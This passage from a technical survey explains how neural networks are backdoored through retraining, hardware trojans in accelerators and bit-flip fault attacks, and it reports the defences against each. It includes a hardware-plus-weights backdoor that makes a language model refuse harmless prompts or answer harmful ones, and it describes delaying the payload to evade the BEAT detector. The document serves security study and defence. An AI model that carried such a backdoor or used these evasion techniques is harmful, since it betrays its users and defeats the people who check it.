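where V(y) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the amount of smoothing. In one test, smoothing raised the altered network's clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%.

Reconstructing the training data was by far the slowest part of the attack. For the face network it took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), compared with 13 minutes for the trigger and under four hours for retraining. The paper's claim that the attack takes less than a day holds only for the smaller networks. However, Liu and colleagues used a laptop without a graphics processor, according to their conference slides. Defenders have since used reconstruction too. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes DeepInspect, a detector that rebuilds training data to check a network without the original data.

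### Retraining only the later layers

Each reconstructed image x_k, for person k, goes into the new training set twice:

(x_k, k) and (T(x_k), t)

The plain copy keeps its own label, and the copy with the trigger gets the target label t. The attacker starts from the published weights and retrains only the layers after the selected neuron. Because the earlier layers stay the same, the trigger still excites the neuron just as strongly.

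In the paper's illustration, retraining raises the weight between the selected neuron and the target from 0.5 to 1. When the trigger is present and the neuron's activation is 10, the neuron's contribution to the target's score rises from 5 to 10. At an activation of 0.1, the contribution rises only from 0.05 to 0.1. Retraining also lowers other weights leading to the target, to keep the network from misclassifying ordinary faces as the target.

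The attack worked best with neurons in the middle of the network. A neuron near the input responds to only a small part of the image, so most of the patch has no effect on it. Choosing a neuron near the output leaves few layers after it to retrain.

### Why a ready-made logo worked poorly

An attacker might prefer a real company logo, which would look less suspicious than a patch of odd colours. According to Liu and colleagues, however, an arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly but none strongly. In their example, adding 5 to the target's score through a neuron with an activation of 0.1 would require raising the weight by 50, compared with 0.5 for an activation of 10. Any ordinary photograph that produced the same 0.1 activation would then get the same boost.

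The Purdue researchers tested a variant that used a given logo as the trigger. They found the neurons that reacted most to the logo and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. Clean accuracy on faces fell from 78% to 65%, and the attack succeeded on 64% of original images. The variant also assumed access to some training data and changed the weights differently from the main attack, so these results don't show how much of the gap between the two attacks the logo alone caused.

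Another shortcut is to skip the hidden neuron and compute a patch that directly maximises the target's output. In a comparison on the face network, both versions had a clean accuracy of 78.0%. The patch for the hidden neuron succeeded on 100% of both original and external images, but the patch for the output neuron succeeded on only 18.7% of original images and 39.7% of external images.

The search had brought that output to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1, but with zeros around the patch. In a photograph, the face around the patch also affects the output. Liu and colleagues add that the pixels in the patch are only weakly connected to the output, and that there are no layers after the output neuron where retraining could strengthen that connection. The result is close to a universal adversarial patch on a network with no backdoor.

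### Results on five networks

Liu and colleagues attacked networks for five different tasks. The driving network controlled a car in a simulator.

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy after the attack | Loss, in points | Success on original data | Success on external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Patch on 7% of the image | 75.4% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken numbers | Noise in 10% of the recording | 96% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
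| Estimating age from a face | Patch on 7% of the image | 55.6% | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Judging a sentence's attitude | 5 words out of 64 | 75.5% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Driving | Roadside billboard | not applicable | none | not applicable | not applicable |

On average, the attack added 2.35% error on original data. With the trigger present, it succeeded on 96.58% of original inputs and 97.15% of external ones. These averages exclude the driving network, which outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 instead of a label. Its steering error was 0.018 before and after the attack, but rose to 0.393 when the billboard was in view. The attackers had trained it to turn slightly right at the billboard, and the simulated car eventually left the track.

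The success rates for sentences are probably inflated, because the paper's definition of success doesn't exclude sentences that already belonged to the target class, "positive". On a balanced test with two classes, an accurate network with no backdoor would have a success rate of about 50% under this definition.

The face results depended heavily on the trigger's appearance. With an opaque square patch, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of original images. The rate fell to 86.8% at 30% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. The paper's summary lists the face trigger as 70% transparent, but its detailed figures suggest that the 95.5% in the table comes from a logo-shaped patch at 30% transparency. Shrinking the patch from 7% to 4% of the image increased the loss of clean accuracy from 6.1 to 22.8 points. On external images, nearly all of these variants succeeded every time, so testing only on strangers'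 faces would have hidden the differences.

An attacker who also has a public test dataset can make the altered network look better than the original by including that dataset in the retraining. This raised the age network's accuracy by 7.9 points, although the attack's success rate on original images fell to 84.9%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain comes from overfitting to the dataset, but a user who compared the two networks on that dataset would choose the one with the backdoor.

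The backdoor also partly survived transfer learning. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the altered age network to recognise gender instead. The resulting network was right on 76.2% of clean images but only 56.0% of images with the trigger, not much better than guessing. A network derived from the unaltered original scored 76.7% on clean images and 74.8% with the trigger. As with the Swedish road signs, the attacker could still cause errors but could no longer choose the answer.

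### Looking for a suspicious pattern in the mistakes

Liu and colleagues suggest detecting the attack by examining a network's wrong answers. The unaltered face network spread its mistakes almost evenly over the 2,622 people. The altered network misidentified far more faces as the target than as anyone else, because retraining had made that answer more likely in general. The user needs enough labeled images for this check but doesn't need to know the trigger.

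The pattern is not reliable for backdoors in general. Wang, Yao and colleagues report in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that the check consistently failed on one of their backdoored networks, a classifier for German traffic signs. They planted that backdoor by poisoning the training data, so the result doesn't show that the check fails against the Purdue attack.

Wang and colleagues also examined two altered face networks that the Purdue group had published, and found two weaknesses. Patches about 9% and 16% of the size of the original triggers also activated the backdoors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to side effects on neurons other than the selected one. The backdoors were also easy to remove. One round of retraining on clean images cut their success rates from 99.9% to 10.9% and from 97.6% to zero, while the rates for four backdoors planted by poisoning stayed above 93%. However, a user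 needs suitable photographs to retrain a network, and the publisher may not have released any.

Defenders can also exploit the attack's reliance on a single neuron. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a scanner whose first author also led the work on the attack, raises the activation of one hidden neuron at a time and checks whether the network starts giving the same answer for every input. From the suspicious neurons, it reconstructed triggers that worked on all the test images for three networks altered by the Purdue method. *ABS* assumes that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, so an attacker who spreads the backdoor over several may evade detection.

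### Fitting the trigger to the network

The attack remains a standard test case for defences. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a study of backdoor detection, used it alongside newer attacks and measured success rates above 98%.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, describe the common goal of backdoor attacks as minimising the average of

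ℓ(G(T(x)), t) + λ · ℓ(G(x), y)

where ℓ measures the error of an answer, y is the correct label and λ balances the backdoor against clean accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' attack, the trigger T is fixed and training adjusts only the network G. The Purdue attacker first fits T to the published network and then adjusts G. A later attack optimises both together, which Pang and colleagues found made backdoors much more effective and harder to detect. They also found that training a backdoored network from scratch often worked better than altering a finished one, so an attacker who has the training data may have little reason to use the Purdue method.

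Other attacks don't retrain the network. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) edits the weights directly. Attackers who flip bits in memory can change only a few weights. Several of them compute their triggers much as the Purdue group did, because changing a weight has more effect when the trigger strongly activates the neuron whose output that weight multiplies.

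## Trojans built into the chip that runs the network

The attacks described so far all change the network's weights, so a suspicious user can at least examine the weights. An attacker who alters the chip that does the arithmetic can leave them unchanged. Many devices run their networks on an accelerator, a chip (or part of one) designed to multiply and add large arrays of numbers quickly. A hardware trojan in an accelerator is a malicious circuit in which one part detects a rare condition and another, called the payload, then changes the computation.

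Most chip companies buy ready-made circuit designs from other firms, combine them using other firms' software and send the result to a factory, often abroad. Someone at any of these stages could add a malicious circuit. *HAMLOCK* cites documented backdoors in military-grade chips but notes that such incidents have not been widely observed in AI accelerators. The evidence on these attacks comes from research prototypes, several of which never ran on a chip.

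### A circuit that reacts to one image

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) presented what they called the first hardware trojan attack on a neural network. Their attacker acts after the designer has wired a trained network into the chip, and so has the network's structure and weights but not its training or test data. The trigger is one particular image, rather than a sticker that works on many images.

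The attacker picks a layer and runs the trigger image through the network up to that point, which gives a list of activations H. The task is then to find a small change p, so that the remaining layers turn H + p into the target class. Clements and Lao adapted a method for making adversarial examples that alters as few pixels as possible, but applied it to neurons instead of pixels. For each neuron i, they calculated how a slight increase in its activation would change the probability P of each class, and combined the results into a score:

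S_i = β₁ · |∂P_s/∂H_i| + β₂ · ∂P_t/∂H_i + β₃ · Σ |∂P_k/∂H_i|

Here s is the class the network currently predicts, t is the target and k runs over all other classes. A term counts only if the change helps the attacker, meaning that P_t rises and the other probabilities fall. The β's set the importance of each aim. The attacker raises the activation of the neuron with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats until the label changes. The attacker uses a second score to choose which activations to lower. Every activation must stay within the range that the Trojan-free network allows.

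In the toy road-sign classifier with its original weights, the bright red stop sign gives h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0. Raising h3 doesn't change the scores, because its weights in the final layer are zero. Raising h2 to 0.8, which is within its normal range, lifts the speed-limit score to 1.6, above the stop score of 1.4. The trojan therefore needs one circuit that detects this sign's three input values and another that adds 0.8 to h2.

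Clements and Lao tested the method on two seven-layer networks. One classified MNIST digits with over 99% accuracy, and the other classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with over 80%. With ordinary test images as triggers, the attack produced the chosen label in 97% to 100% of trials, whichever layer they altered. In the fifth layer of the digit network, it changed 0.39% of the neurons on average, or about 23 of 5,880. The abstract gives 0.03%, or about two neurons, but that figure is for attacks in which any wrong answer counts as a success. The photograph network usually needed more changes, about 266 neurons in its second layer. The networks' answers on the test data stayed the same.

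These were software experiments. Clements and Lao sketched two possible circuits but built neither, so they did not measure how large a circuit must be to recognise the trigger. *HAMLOCK* argues that this approach would need a lot of hardware for an ordinary backdoor, because the same sticker produces different activations on different images.

### Thirty weights replaced on their way into the chip

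Manufacturers usually design accelerators before the networks that will run on them exist. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a trojan that the attacker can program later. Someone adds the empty trojan to the chip during design or manufacture. Once the chip is in use, for example in a car, the attacker gains access to it, extracts the network, computes a backdoor and loads it into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable capabilities, but consider them within reach of states and multinational companies.

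An accelerator rarely has room for a whole network, so it loads the weights from external memory a portion at a time. The trojan stores a few replacement weights and a list of where they belong. When a portion containing one of those locations arrives, the trojan substitutes its own values before the arithmetic starts, leaving the copy in external memory unchanged.

Because the trojan has little storage, the backdoor must change very few weights. As in the Purdue attack, the researchers computed a trigger that strongly excites one neuron. They then retrained only the last layer, using 30 photographs of stop signs that they had taken in their own city, to minimise the sum over all photographs of

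ℓ(G(x), s) + ℓ(G(T(x)), t) + λ · ‖δ‖

where s is "stop", t is "right of way" and δ is the list of changes to the weights. The last term penalises changes. Afterwards, they kept only the largest changes, as many as the backdoor needed.

The best way to measure ‖δ‖ depended on quantisation. Penalising the number of changed weights produced a backdoor that changed only two weights, but by very large amounts. One unusually large weight increases the layer's shared scaling factor, Δ. If Δ is 0.05 and the backdoor needs a weight of 12.7, twice the maximum of 6.35, Δ has to double, and a weight of 0.40 is stored as 4 instead of 8. The trojan would then have to replace nearly all of the layer's roughly 44,000 weights. Penalising the total size of the changes avoided this problem and still changed only seven weights, compared with 60 for the Purdue method with a trigger of the same size.

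Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, using a network that recognizes German traffic signs. On the device, seven changes were no longer enough, because rounding to 8 bits had weakened the backdoor. With 30 changes, the network read 78% of the stop signs carrying the trigger as right-of-way signs, and further changes raised this to only about 83%. The abstract's claim that the backdoor works "reliably" is therefore generous. The trigger was large, covering 6.25% of the image.

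However, the attack was very hard to notice. The 30 weights make up 0.069% of the last layer and a far smaller share of the whole network. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as for the trojan-free quantised network. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

The researchers showed that the substitution works, but they loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits cannot be reconfigured, so an attacker would need a hidden programming interface, which the experiment did not test.

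### Attackers who know nothing about the network

Data travelling between an accelerator and its external memory passes through a memory controller, which is often a purchased design. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, describes a trojan for this component that requires no knowledge of the network. It detects input images with a particular repeating geometric pattern and then sets intermediate results to zero. This causes errors, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives. The trojan took up 0.088% of the controller's area. A later version, described in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), instead writes an adversarial patch into the image data, which can push an unmodified network towards a class the attacker chooses. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*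 (2026) lists memory controllers that stream weights among the usual parts of accelerators for language models.

An attacker can also tamper with the software that creates the chip design. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) modifies FINN, a tool that translates a quantised network into circuits for an FPGA, so that it adds a circuit that counts the inputs the network has processed. In the most damaging version, the trojan forced the same answer from the fifth input onwards, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93.0% to 10.1%. The trojan falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor because nothing in the input triggers it. FINN's built-in check missed it because the check tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reached five. A buyer who tried a few dozen images would notice this version, but an attacker could set the count much higher.

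### Half of the backdoor in the weights

In *HAMLOCK*, the network detects the trigger and the chip changes the answer. The toy classifier could be used in this attack unaltered, with its idle third neuron, h3, detecting the trigger. If the chip adds 1.6 to the speed-limit score whenever h3 is positive, the system will classify the stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. On a chip without the Trojan, the same network classifies the sign correctly.

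Real networks seldom contain such a neuron, so the attacker edits one to three neurons to respond strongly to the trigger. The circuit then only has to check a few bits of each activation. On four image datasets, the edited networks gave the target label for at most 0.6% of triggered images without the trojan and 93% to 100% with it active. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. The circuit added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and up to 3.4% to the power consumption of the smallest design. These figures come from chip-design software, since nobody manufactured the chip.

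*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to language models. Four of the five researchers had also worked on HAMLOCK. A trigger word can appear anywhere in a text, and the surrounding text affects the activations it produces. When the researchers made the signal strong enough to detect 98% of triggers, a scanner flagged 87.5% of the triggered prompts. They therefore had the circuit check which activation was larger in each of up to eight pairs. This ordering can identify the trigger even if no single activation is unusual.

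The payload also had to change, because adding a fixed number to one score cannot produce a coherent reply. Amgain and colleagues stored the malicious behaviour in the weights in a form that ordinary inputs do not activate. When the circuit detects the trigger, it briefly overwrites a few activations with extreme values, which switch the behaviour on. With the trojan active, Llama-2-7B refused 99.7% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 9.4% without it. A version that made the model comply with harmful requests succeeded on 82% of them. The attack also worked when the trigger appeared only in the model's reply, so filtering the user's prompts would not stop it.

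One side effect was that Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, refused 5.1% of ordinary requests without the trigger, up from 1.7%. The researchers measured success rates on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, but the circuit that added only ten basic logic elements was part of an FPGA design for a model with 260,000 weights.

### Finding a malicious circuit

Inspecting the model file reveals nothing about the trojans that Clements and Lao or Warnecke and colleagues describe, because the file contains the unaltered network. Its checksum, which shows whether a file has changed, will also match. The HAMLOCK attack does alter the weights, but scanners such as Neural Cleanse look for a pattern that changes the network's answers, and the trigger has no such effect on a computer without the trojaned chip. In *HAMLOCK*, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the altered networks.

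A user can instead run the same inputs through the finished device and a software copy of the quantised network. Warnecke and colleagues note that differences in the outputs could expose the manipulation, though not the trigger. As with a validation set, this works only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. Checking every input during normal use would catch the attack when it happens, but the user would then be running the whole network in software again. Shuffling the order in which the weights stream into the chip would stop Warnecke and colleagues' trojan from locating the ones to replace, but would not reveal that the trojan is there.

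Some tests look for suspicious answers without a second copy for comparison. One of them, BEAT, detected 93% to 97% of the triggered prompts when Amgain and colleagues used their trojan to obtain harmful replies. When they delayed the payload until the model had written 32 tokens of an ordinary refusal, detection fell to 5% to 12%. This delay was an adaptation to BEAT, although they write that the attack evades defences without being adapted to them.

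Side-channel analysis measures a circuit's physical behavior, such as its power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) explains that a dormant trojan may leave a faint trace in the power consumption, while an active one causes a pronounced deviation. But testers need to know what to expect from a clean chip, and if the trojan was already in a purchased design, every chip made from that design contains it. Clements and Lao add that normal variation between chips can hide a small trojan.

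*HAMLOCK* calls its trojan undetectable on these grounds, but bases this claim on the circuit's estimated size. Neither that study nor the one on language models ran side-channel tests on a physical chip, so it is still unknown how well such tests would detect these trojans.

Investigators can also take a chip apart, photograph it layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct its circuits. They would then have to recognise a few malicious parts in an unfamiliar design. Warnecke and colleagues regard this as the only method that could find their trojan, but consider it impractical. Even a government with the equipment could examine only a small number of chips.

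Keeping a trojan out of a chip requires control over the whole supply chain. A company can restrict access to its design files, vet its employees and check its design software, or it can publish the design so that outsiders can examine it. Neither approach stops a factory from making a different circuit, so Warnecke and colleagues conclude that security-critical uses also need a trusted factory.

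Designers sometimes try to protect a chip from a dishonest factory with logic locking, which makes the circuit work correctly only with a secret key. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes how the factory could search for a wrong key that makes the accelerator misclassify one kind of input but leaves its other answers largely intact, then sell chips set to that key.

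## Bit flips that ruin a network: the first fault attacks

An attacker can make a chip give wrong answers without a hardware trojan by disturbing it while it runs, which security researchers call fault injection. They have long used it against smartcards, for example to extract secret keys or get past a PIN check. From 2017 onwards, several groups tried it on neural networks. Their attacks had no trigger, so they did not create backdoors, and many just made the network useless. But they showed how few stored bits an attacker has to change to control a network's answers.

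### One large change or many small ones

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first two attacks. This group is different from the Purdue team. Both attacks change a network's parameters (its weights and biases) to make it misclassify one particular image.

The single bias attack changes one bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its sum. In the toy road-sign classifier, all biases in the final layer are zero, and the bright red stop sign gets a stop score of 1.4. If an attacker raises the speed-limit bias to 1.5, the network classifies this sign as a speed limit. But the bias applies to every input, so the network also mislabels every other stop sign with r − w below 0.75.

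The attacker can also change a bias in a hidden layer. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021), this works only if the change is very large and the network uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. ReLU has no upper limit, so it passes a huge sum on to the next layer, whereas the output of an older function such as the sigmoid never exceeds 1.

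The gradient descent attack is meant to do less damage to other inputs. It calculates how slightly changing each parameter would affect the probability of the wrong label, then adjusts many parameters a little to raise that probability. *SNIFF* (2020) compares this to a standard method for making adversarial examples, except that the attack changes the parameters instead of the image. In the final layer, a weight's effect on a score is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the largest changes go to weights on neurons that the chosen image strongly activates. Images that activate other neurons keep nearly the same scores.

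This method changes too many parameters for a practical fault attack, so Liu and colleagues added a compression step. It resets the smallest change to zero, checks that the image still gets the wrong label, and repeats. Even with this step, Dumont and colleagues estimate that the attack changes around a thousand parameters, or hundreds for a typical modern network on small colour photographs. Liu and colleagues tested both attacks only in software and did not show that anyone could cause these faults in a real device.

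### A laser pulse that skips one instruction

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) reported the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They opened the package of a cheap microcontroller, ran a small network on it and fired an infrared laser at the chip while it computed one neuron's activation function. The pulse made the processor skip a single instruction.

| Activation function | Normal output | Output after the fault |
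|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 1 / (1 + e^x), which is 1 minus the normal output |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 | 2 / (1 + e^(2x)) − 1, which is the normal output with its sign reversed |

For the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, the fault skipped the instruction that negates the exponent. For ReLU, it skipped the jump past the code that sets the output to zero, so the processor ran that code even when the sum was positive. Faults in softmax, the function that produces the final probabilities, gave either no output or invalid values.

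The network on the chip had only 12 hidden neurons and did no useful task. To estimate the effect on a working classifier, Breier and colleagues simulated the same faults in random neurons in the last hidden layer of networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks misclassified more than half of the images only when the faults hit at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations, or at least three quarters with ReLU. An attacker would therefore need many well-timed pulses for each image, and could not choose which wrong answer the network gave.

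Dumont and colleagues later used a laser to turn a chosen bit of a number from 0 to 1 as a 32-bit microcontroller read it from flash memory. With two beams, they changed two bits at once. The stored number stayed the same, so examining the memory afterwards would not reveal the attack. They could not turn a 1 into a 0, and they did not try the method on a network's weights.

### Hiding a few chosen mistakes

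Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, returned to changing parameters and tried to keep the damage out of sight. Their attacker has a set of R images, wants wrong labels for S of them, and wants the network to keep classifying the others correctly. The attacker has white-box access and can set any parameter to any value. The attack looks for the list of changes δ that minimises

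D(δ) + Σ c_i · max(0, highest other score − score of the wanted label)

The sum runs over all R images. The wanted label is the attacker's target for the S chosen images and the correct label for the rest. Each term becomes zero once the wanted label has the highest score, and c_i sets the importance of image i. In the toy classifier, the bright red stop sign has scores of 1.4 and 0, so its term starts at 1.4 times c_i if the target is "speed limit". D either counts the changed parameters or measures the overall size of the changes. Zhao and colleagues solved this with a standard optimisation method that alternates between keeping the changes small and getting the labels right, while pulling the two solutions together.

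The aim resembles the two conditions for a backdoor, but it applies only to a fixed list of images, which does not include new photographs of the same objects.

The attack was better hidden when it protected more images. The researchers tested it on a network for handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 99.5%, and one for small colour photographs, with an accuracy of 79.5%. When they wanted 16 wrong answers and protected only 34 other images, accuracy on the digits fell to 29.7%, but protecting 984 images kept it at 96.9%. With a single wrong answer and 999 protected images, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on the digits and 1.0 on the photographs. The smallest reductions from the 2017 attacks were 3.86 and 2.35 points. When the researchers sought up to about ten wrong answers, nearly all of them succeeded, but when they sought more, they still got only about ten.

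Changing only the biases worked for one or two images but failed completely for four, which explains why the single bias attack can do little more than it did in 2017.

The attack also altered 1,026 of the final layer's 2,010 parameters to misclassify one digit while protecting nine others, even when the method was designed to keep that number low. Each change could involve several bits. Such changes are easy for someone with access to the weight file, but not for an attacker using a laser or Rowhammer.

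### Testing every bit

Hong and colleagues started from the premise that a fault attacker can realistically flip one bit. *Terminal Brain Damage* measures the effect of single flips on 19 image classifiers, each with between 22,000 and 138 million parameters stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight smallest networks, which classify handwritten digits, one at a time, and tested the network after each flip. Doing the same for the largest network would have taken about 942 days on their computers. For medium-sized networks, they therefore flipped only the exponent bits and tested on a tenth of the images. For the five largest, they flipped only the highest exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters, so those results probably miss some damaging flips.

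They measured damage by the relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative drop in accuracy of more than 0.1, for example from 90% to below 81%.

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the remaining one, 99% were. Most of the networks also had at least one parameter where a single flip caused a relative accuracy drop of over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that networks tolerate random errors well, but their tests measured average damage, while an attacker looks for the worst case. In one of those tests, corrupting 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters lowered accuracy by no more than 5%.

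### Why half of the parameters are vulnerable

The highest exponent bit explains this, because it is 0 for any number with a magnitude below 2, which includes most parameters, and flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. The next three exponent bits are already 1 for magnitudes between roughly 0.00003 and 2, so flipping one of them only makes the number smaller.

A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can change a typical parameter by at most 1, and a flip of the sign bit by at most 2. Neither change is enough to do serious damage. Hong and colleagues found roughly 1.56 million damaging flips across five networks, all from 0 to 1.

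A bit flip can make nearly any parameter enormous, but only about half are vulnerable, because the damage depends on the parameter's sign. If a positive weight becomes huge, the neuron's activation does too, and it outweighs the other inputs to the next layer. If a negative weight becomes huge, the sum is a huge negative number, which ReLU replaces with zero. The network then loses one neuron for those inputs, which usually does little harm. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative numbers through, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50% to 99%. Making the network twice as wide left the share unchanged, and two common training techniques that keep weights small reduced it only slightly.

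Some flips did more specific damage. In smaller networks, the researchers looked for single flips that would make the network give one chosen image a chosen wrong label while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. In one digit classifier, flipping one bit in any of 141 parameters could make the network read a particular 4 as a 6. Each of these flips achieved the goal of the fault sneaking attack for a single image.

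### Attackers who can aim and attackers who cannot

Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can choose which bit to flip, from a blind one, who can't. A surgical attacker who knows the network can pick a vulnerable parameter. One who doesn't can flip the highest exponent bit of any parameter, which would succeed 42% of the time on VGG16, a large image classifier. A blind attacker hits one of a parameter's 32 bits at random, so the estimate falls to 42% / 32, or about 1.3% per flip.

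An attacker may be able to choose which bit to flip in a private network by studying only the public network it was built from. When a company uses transfer learning, the layers it does not retrain keep their published weights. In two networks built this way, a traffic-sign classifier and a flower classifier, every vulnerable parameter in the unchanged layers was also vulnerable in the original network.

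The researchers simulated Rowhammer attacks using records of bit flips that others had measured in 12 memory setups. They had first built the attack on real machines, but decided that results from their own memory chips would not generalise. The surgical attacker had to test between 4 and 4,679 memory rows before finding a usable flip, with a median of 64. At the assumed speed, the search would take between one second and 16 minutes.

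For the blind attacker, the researchers ran 25 simulated attacks on VGG16 for each memory setup. On average, 15.6 of the 25 succeeded, because each attack caused many flips and needed only one damaging flip. Successes ranged from 24 on the most vulnerable memory to one on the least vulnerable, where a single flip destroyed 99.9% of the network's accuracy. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 attacks, since the weights fill most of its memory. The simulation allowed flips only in the victim program's memory, whereas a real blind attacker might also hit other programs or the operating system.

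### Limiting the damage

If huge activations cause the damage, capping them should help. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which also caps activations at 6. They then tried a gentler version that capped each layer at the highest activation they had seen there on ordinary images.

| Network | Cap on activations | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 56.5% | 47.3% |
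| AlexNet | 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Normal maximum of each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Normal maximum of each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

The fixed cap cut AlexNet's vulnerable parameters from 47% to 3% but lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points, because the network had never trained with it. The gentler version achieved most of the benefit without lowering accuracy. A small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 from the start also lost no accuracy, and only 1.4% of its parameters were vulnerable. No such cap protects the final layer, which uses softmax instead of ReLU. An attacker who can choose which parameter to corrupt needs only one vulnerable parameter, and a network with millions of parameters still has many even if only a few percent are vulnerable.

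The other remedy was to store the weights as small integers. With 8-bit weights, the share of vulnerable parameters in a digit classifier fell from 49% to zero, while its accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. A single flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, which was never enough to cause a relative accuracy drop above 0.1 in this network. Hong and colleagues worried about the burden of retraining large networks in this format, but that worry was probably exaggerated. In tests published the same year on four large image classifiers, converting the finished weights to 8 bits without retraining reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

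### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

Quantised networks therefore looked safe from single flips. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed that a few well-chosen flips could still destroy their accuracy.

Choosing them is hard because there are so many combinations. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, stores its 8-bit weights in about 93.5 million bits, and nobody can test every set of 13. Rakin and colleagues used derivatives to narrow down the choice. Let L be the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers on a sample of images have moved from its original answers. The rule for reading an 8-bit weight W then gives the effect of each bit:

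∂L/∂b_i = 2^i · Δ · ∂L/∂W, for the lower seven bits  
∂L/∂b₇ = −128 · Δ · ∂L/∂W, for the top bit

For example, a weight stored as 00000101, or 5, has the value 0.25 when Δ = 0.05. If ∂L/∂W is 0.2, the derivative of the loss is −1.28 for the top bit, 0.64 for b₆ and 0.01 for b₀. The top bit has the largest effect, but flipping it from 0 to 1 would lower the loss. The best bit to flip within this weight is b₆, which raises the weight from 0.25 to 3.45. In general, the attacker flips a 0 only if its derivative is positive and a 1 only if its derivative is negative.

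Derivatives describe small changes, and a flip can be a large one, so the attack also tests its candidates. In each layer, it finds the most promising bit, flips it, runs the sample images through the network, records the loss and restores the bit. After testing every layer, it keeps only the flip that raised the loss most. It then recalculates the derivatives for the damaged network and starts again, so each new flip takes the earlier ones into account.

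The attacker needs the network's structure and weights, but no training data or correct labels. A sample of a few hundred images is enough. Rakin and colleagues repeated each attack five times on networks that classify photographs into 1,000 classes, and counted the bit flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2% (random guessing would give 0.1%).

| Network | Bits that store the weights | Accuracy before the attack | Median number of flips |
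|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

For comparison, flipping 100 random bits in the quantised ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. (The 69.8% accuracy in the abstract is from before quantisation.) Flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight was enough to ruin the floating-point version. Quantisation therefore protects well against accidental bit flips and attackers who choose bits blindly, but much less against attackers who know the weights.

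Using even fewer bits per weight did not help. On small colour photographs, networks with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights all failed after similar numbers of flips, with medians between 7 and 21.

In at least one network, a version of VGG16, the damage depended on which layer the flips were in. When the researchers allowed flips only in the first layer, 20 reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. An early error spreads and grows as it passes through the later layers. The fault sneaking attack needed the fewest changes in the last layer because it aimed to affect only a few images, and a change close to the output is easier to confine to them.

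Rakin and colleagues simulated all the flips. An attacker using Rowhammer can flip only the bits whose memory cells happen to be weak. DeepHammer, a later attack, took this restriction into account.

### Single flips in large language models

*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit reduced the accuracy of several language models to nearly zero, even though such models have billions of weights. These bits occurred in many layers and in several kinds of parameters, and a flip chosen for one task usually damaged performance on others too. According to *TFL* (2026), the affected models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

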